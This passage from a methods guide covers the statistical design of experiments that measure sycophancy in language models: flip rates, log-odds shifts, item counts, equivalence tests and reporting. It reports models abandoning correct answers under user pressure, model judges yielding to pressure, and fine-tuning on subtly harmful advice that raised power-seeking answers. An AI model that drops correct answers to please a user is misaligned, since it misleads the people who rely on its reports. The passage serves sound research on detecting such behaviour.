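The effect can be large in real data. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* took answers that a model gave only occasionally and followed each with a user's push towards the model's usual answer. In nine of ten models, the push raised the rate of switching back by 33 to 77 percentage points. But almost any wording produced this switch, which suggests that the models were reverting to their usual answer rather than deferring to the user.

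To find which replies hurt performance, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the full instruction, replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue. On tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. But they made about six replacements per conversation. If a plain rerun had a 10% chance of success each time, six reruns would include at least one success 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore reran some of the conversations with Qwen3-14B without any edit and found that editing still gave a better average result, which is much better evidence than the 48.4%.

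Selecting whole topics has the same effect as selecting items. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior, harmful fine-tuning lowered one score by about 18 points. Kaplan then chose the two kinds with the clearest changes and wrote new questions for them, on which the score dropped by 12 points.

In the geography test, the main analysis should keep all 320 items. To study the flipped items separately, an experimenter can use one set of runs to choose them and a new set, including new clean-context runs, to measure their recovery.

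### What a flip rate hides

The flip rate is the share of answers that change after a push. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* shows that many different behaviors can produce the same rate. It replays a question, an answer and a one-line push from the user, then replays the same transcript without the push. The effect of the push is the difference in how often the answer changes. Without this subtraction, answers that would have changed anyway count as giving in. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with no push.

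The average also depends on the choice of items. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral stories where a model's verdict varied than on those where it was always the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten stories where its verdicts were least consistent and 25.5 points overall. Adding easy items would lower the average even if the model didn't change. But there are so many easy items that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions moved most.

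A model that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. To distinguish the two, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* asked six models for the result of a simple program after many steps. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Sonnet often redid the calculation, showing numerical work in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% for four of the six politely worded challenges. When Haiku showed no work after the user asserted the opposite answer, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

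A fair test compares the flip rate among initially right answers with the flip rate among initially wrong ones, because initial accuracy limits how many corrections and surrenders are possible. *Jagged Judges* reports that pressure on models acting as judges almost always did more harm than good. But if a judge starts out right on 80% of the items, even random flips would turn four right verdicts wrong for each wrong one they correct.

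The geography test can make this distinction by running each pressured arm twice, once with the user pushing the wrong city and once with the user pushing the right one. Let *w* be the shift towards the wrong city in the first case, and *r* the shift towards the right city in the second. Then (*r* + *w*)/2 measures how far the model follows the user, and (*r* − *w*)/2 measures how far pressure moves it towards the truth.

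These shifts should be measured in log-odds, because a probability that starts high has little room to rise in percentage points. Suppose a model gives Rome, the correct answer, a probability of 70% after a neutral history, 90% when the user pushes Rome and 30% when the user pushes New York. The shifts are 1.35 and 1.69 in log-odds. In percentage points they are 20, out of a possible 30, and 40, which makes the model seem to yield twice as much to the wrong answer. On average, the log-odds move 1.52 toward the user's answer and only 0.17 away from the correct one.

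### Reading the answer

The three main ways to read the answer are from the probabilities of the possible labels, from repeated samples, and from free text that a judge classifies. Probabilities are the most precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, reading the probability instead of sampling one answer reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds. In the geography test, the experimenter can compare the probabilities of "Rome" and "New" as the first token. But many services no longer provide token probabilities, and the method doesn't capture the effect of reasoning before answering.

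Repeated samples work with any model, including one that reasons. Miller advises against replacing them with a single sample at temperature zero, where the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Setting the temperature to zero changes the behavior under study and rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance across questions in the same example. It also hides partial effects. If pressure lowers the probability of Rome from 90% to 60%, the answer at temperature zero is Rome both times.

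The reasoning setting can matter more than the readout. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. On questions about gaining power and resources, the model trained on harmful advice had a share of acceptable answers 1 point lower with reasoning on, within the margin of error, and 30 points lower with reasoning off. The change came from training, not from a conversation, but it is a good reason to run a history test with reasoning both on and off where the model allows it.

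The wording of the final request also changes the result. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 22 points after the mild objection "I don't think your answer is right" when it could write a free reply ending in a verdict, but by only 4 points when it had to answer yes or no. Pressure also pushed several models towards the word "no", whichever verdict it stood for. Huang measured similar word preferences without pressure. Asking the model to name a city avoids this problem.

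Free-text answers need a judge, usually another model, which should see the question and the final answer but not the history. A judge that reads the whole conversation is also exposed to the user's pressure, and *Jagged Judges* shows that judges give way to pressure too. The answer can still reveal the history, though. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed the prompts that distinguished three versions of a conversation before judging 27 transcripts. A simple classifier could still identify the version from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

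In the geography test, a judge who reads "You're right, it must be New York" could tell that the user had pressured the model. Asking the model to end with a line containing only the city's name, and showing the judge only that line, removes most such clues. Ordinary software can then replace the judge.

For open-ended answers, a judge's random errors may be a minor problem. When Kaplan had a model classify 600 replies twice, the labels matched 98.5% of the time. The model's errors accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge. Kaplan also argues that a judge's bias cancels out if it is the same before and after a change. But it may not cancel out in a test of history effects. If pressure makes a model apologize and the judge marks down apologetic answers, the bias lowers scores more in the arm with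 pressure.

### How many items

The main comparison uses one number per item, the probability of the pushed city in one arm minus its probability in another. This pairing removes the differences in difficulty between items. Miller gives a formula for the number of items, which for exact probabilities reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest average shift worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the shift across items. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a true shift of size *d* four times out of five. For a shift of 5 points and a standard deviation of 30, *n* is 2.8² × 30² / 5², or about 282.

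Pressure often leaves most items unchanged and completely changes a few, so a standard deviation of 30 points is plausible even when the average shift is 5. The confidence intervals that Shnaidman reports for 500 questions imply standard deviations of about 25 to 51 points, depending on the model and benchmark. At 50 points, the test would need 784 items. A small trial run is the best way to find the standard deviation for a particular model.

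Repeated samples reduce only the noise within each item. Suppose the standard deviation of the true shifts is 30 points and the experimenter has to sample answers from a model about as undecided as the one in Miller's example. One sample per arm would require about 1,330 items. Ten samples per arm would reduce that to about 390, but no number of samples brings it below 282. Asking 28 items ten times each gives 280 answers per arm, but even without sampling noise this test couldn't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 16 points, because items differ in how they respond to pressure and 28 is a small sample of them.

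Variants of an item don't count as new items. If the experimenter asks about Rome and New York in six different ways, the six answers will tend to shift together, and treating them as independent can make a result look far too precise. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

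Resampling by item handles this automatically. The computer draws 320 items at random from the original 320, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps all its arms, samples and variants. The computer then calculates the average shift and repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. Kaplan used this method on 30 questions with six paraphrases each, resampling the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases.

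The interval doesn't account for the choice of pushes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tried two wordings of the same mild objection on the same items, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the effect differed by 20 points. To draw conclusions about pressure in general, an experimenter should write several sets of pushes and report the results for each.

More comparisons also mean more chances of a false alarm. If nothing has any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level still have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. Holm's method controls this by requiring the smallest of the seven *p*-values to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies this correction to all the comparisons, not just those a researcher chooses to report. It can also calculate how many items a test needs. The geography test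 would need about 450 items instead of 282 to detect a 5-point shift at the strictest of these seven thresholds. This is a good reason to name one main comparison in advance, such as silence against the clean context, and treat the others as secondary.

### Claiming that a model has recovered

If a test finds no significant gap after a retraction, the model may have recovered, or the test may have been too small to detect the gap. Claiming recovery therefore requires an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the experimenter sets the largest gap that would not matter, for example 5 points in either direction. The model counts as recovered only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the experimenter runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to show that the gap is below +5 and above −5.

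With 320 items and a standard deviation of 30 points, three estimated gaps would lead to three different conclusions.

| Estimated gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 2.9 to 9.5 | 3.4 to 9.0 | The pressure left a gap |
| 3.0 points | −0.3 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 | Undecided |
| 1.5 points | −1.8 to 4.8 | −1.3 to 4.3 | Restored to within 5 points |

Shnaidman set the limits for recovery in advance but compared only the point estimates with them, not the confidence intervals. For Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA, the gap was 0.009, well inside the limit of 0.025. The reported 95% interval of −0.015 to 0.034 implies a 90% interval of about −0.01 to 0.03, which extends past the limit. Even 500 questions were therefore too few to establish recovery if the whole 90% interval must fall within the limits.

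A narrower margin requires more items. If the true gap is zero and the standard deviation is 30 points, 80% power requires about 308 items for a margin of 5 points and about 1,230 for a margin of 2.5 points. The geography test has 320 items rather than 282 to meet the 308-item requirement.

Opposite changes can cancel out in the average gap, so the experimenter should also count how many answers differ between the silence arm and the clean context, and compare this with how many differ between two clean runs. Even two clean runs will differ on some answers. In *Jagged Judges*, the models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers merely repeated or trivially altered the prompt. Kaplan ran every version of the models twice, and on one set of questions the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten such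 cases would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

### What to report

Readers need the full text of the messages, the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and the settings for temperature, reasoning and memory. They also need the average for every arm, because a 10-point difference between 5% and 15% doesn't mean the same thing as one between 45% and 55%. Each difference should come with an uncertainty interval and the number of items used to calculate it. The report should give separate results for items on which the model was uncertain in the trial run and items on which it was certain. It should also separate right-to-wrong flips from wrong-to-right flips.

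Missing answers need their own column, because leaving them out can make a model look more resistant to pressure than it is. This would happen if a model under pressure refused to choose a city on 30 of the 320 items and would have given in on most of those 30. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* left out invalid replies but checked whether its main results would hold if all of them had gone one way or the other.

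A report should also state which comparisons the experimenter chose before seeing the data. Kaplan fixed the main comparison of each experiment in advance and labeled later analyses as exploratory, but set the 5-point reference for "no effect" only during planning and never formally committed to it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* chose its nine main tests after a first look at the results. It applied Holm's method, which corrects for the number of tests but not for choosing them after seeing results. The paper acknowledges this, and the main result held when it repeated its comparison of opinions and objections with 80 new stories and reworded pushes.
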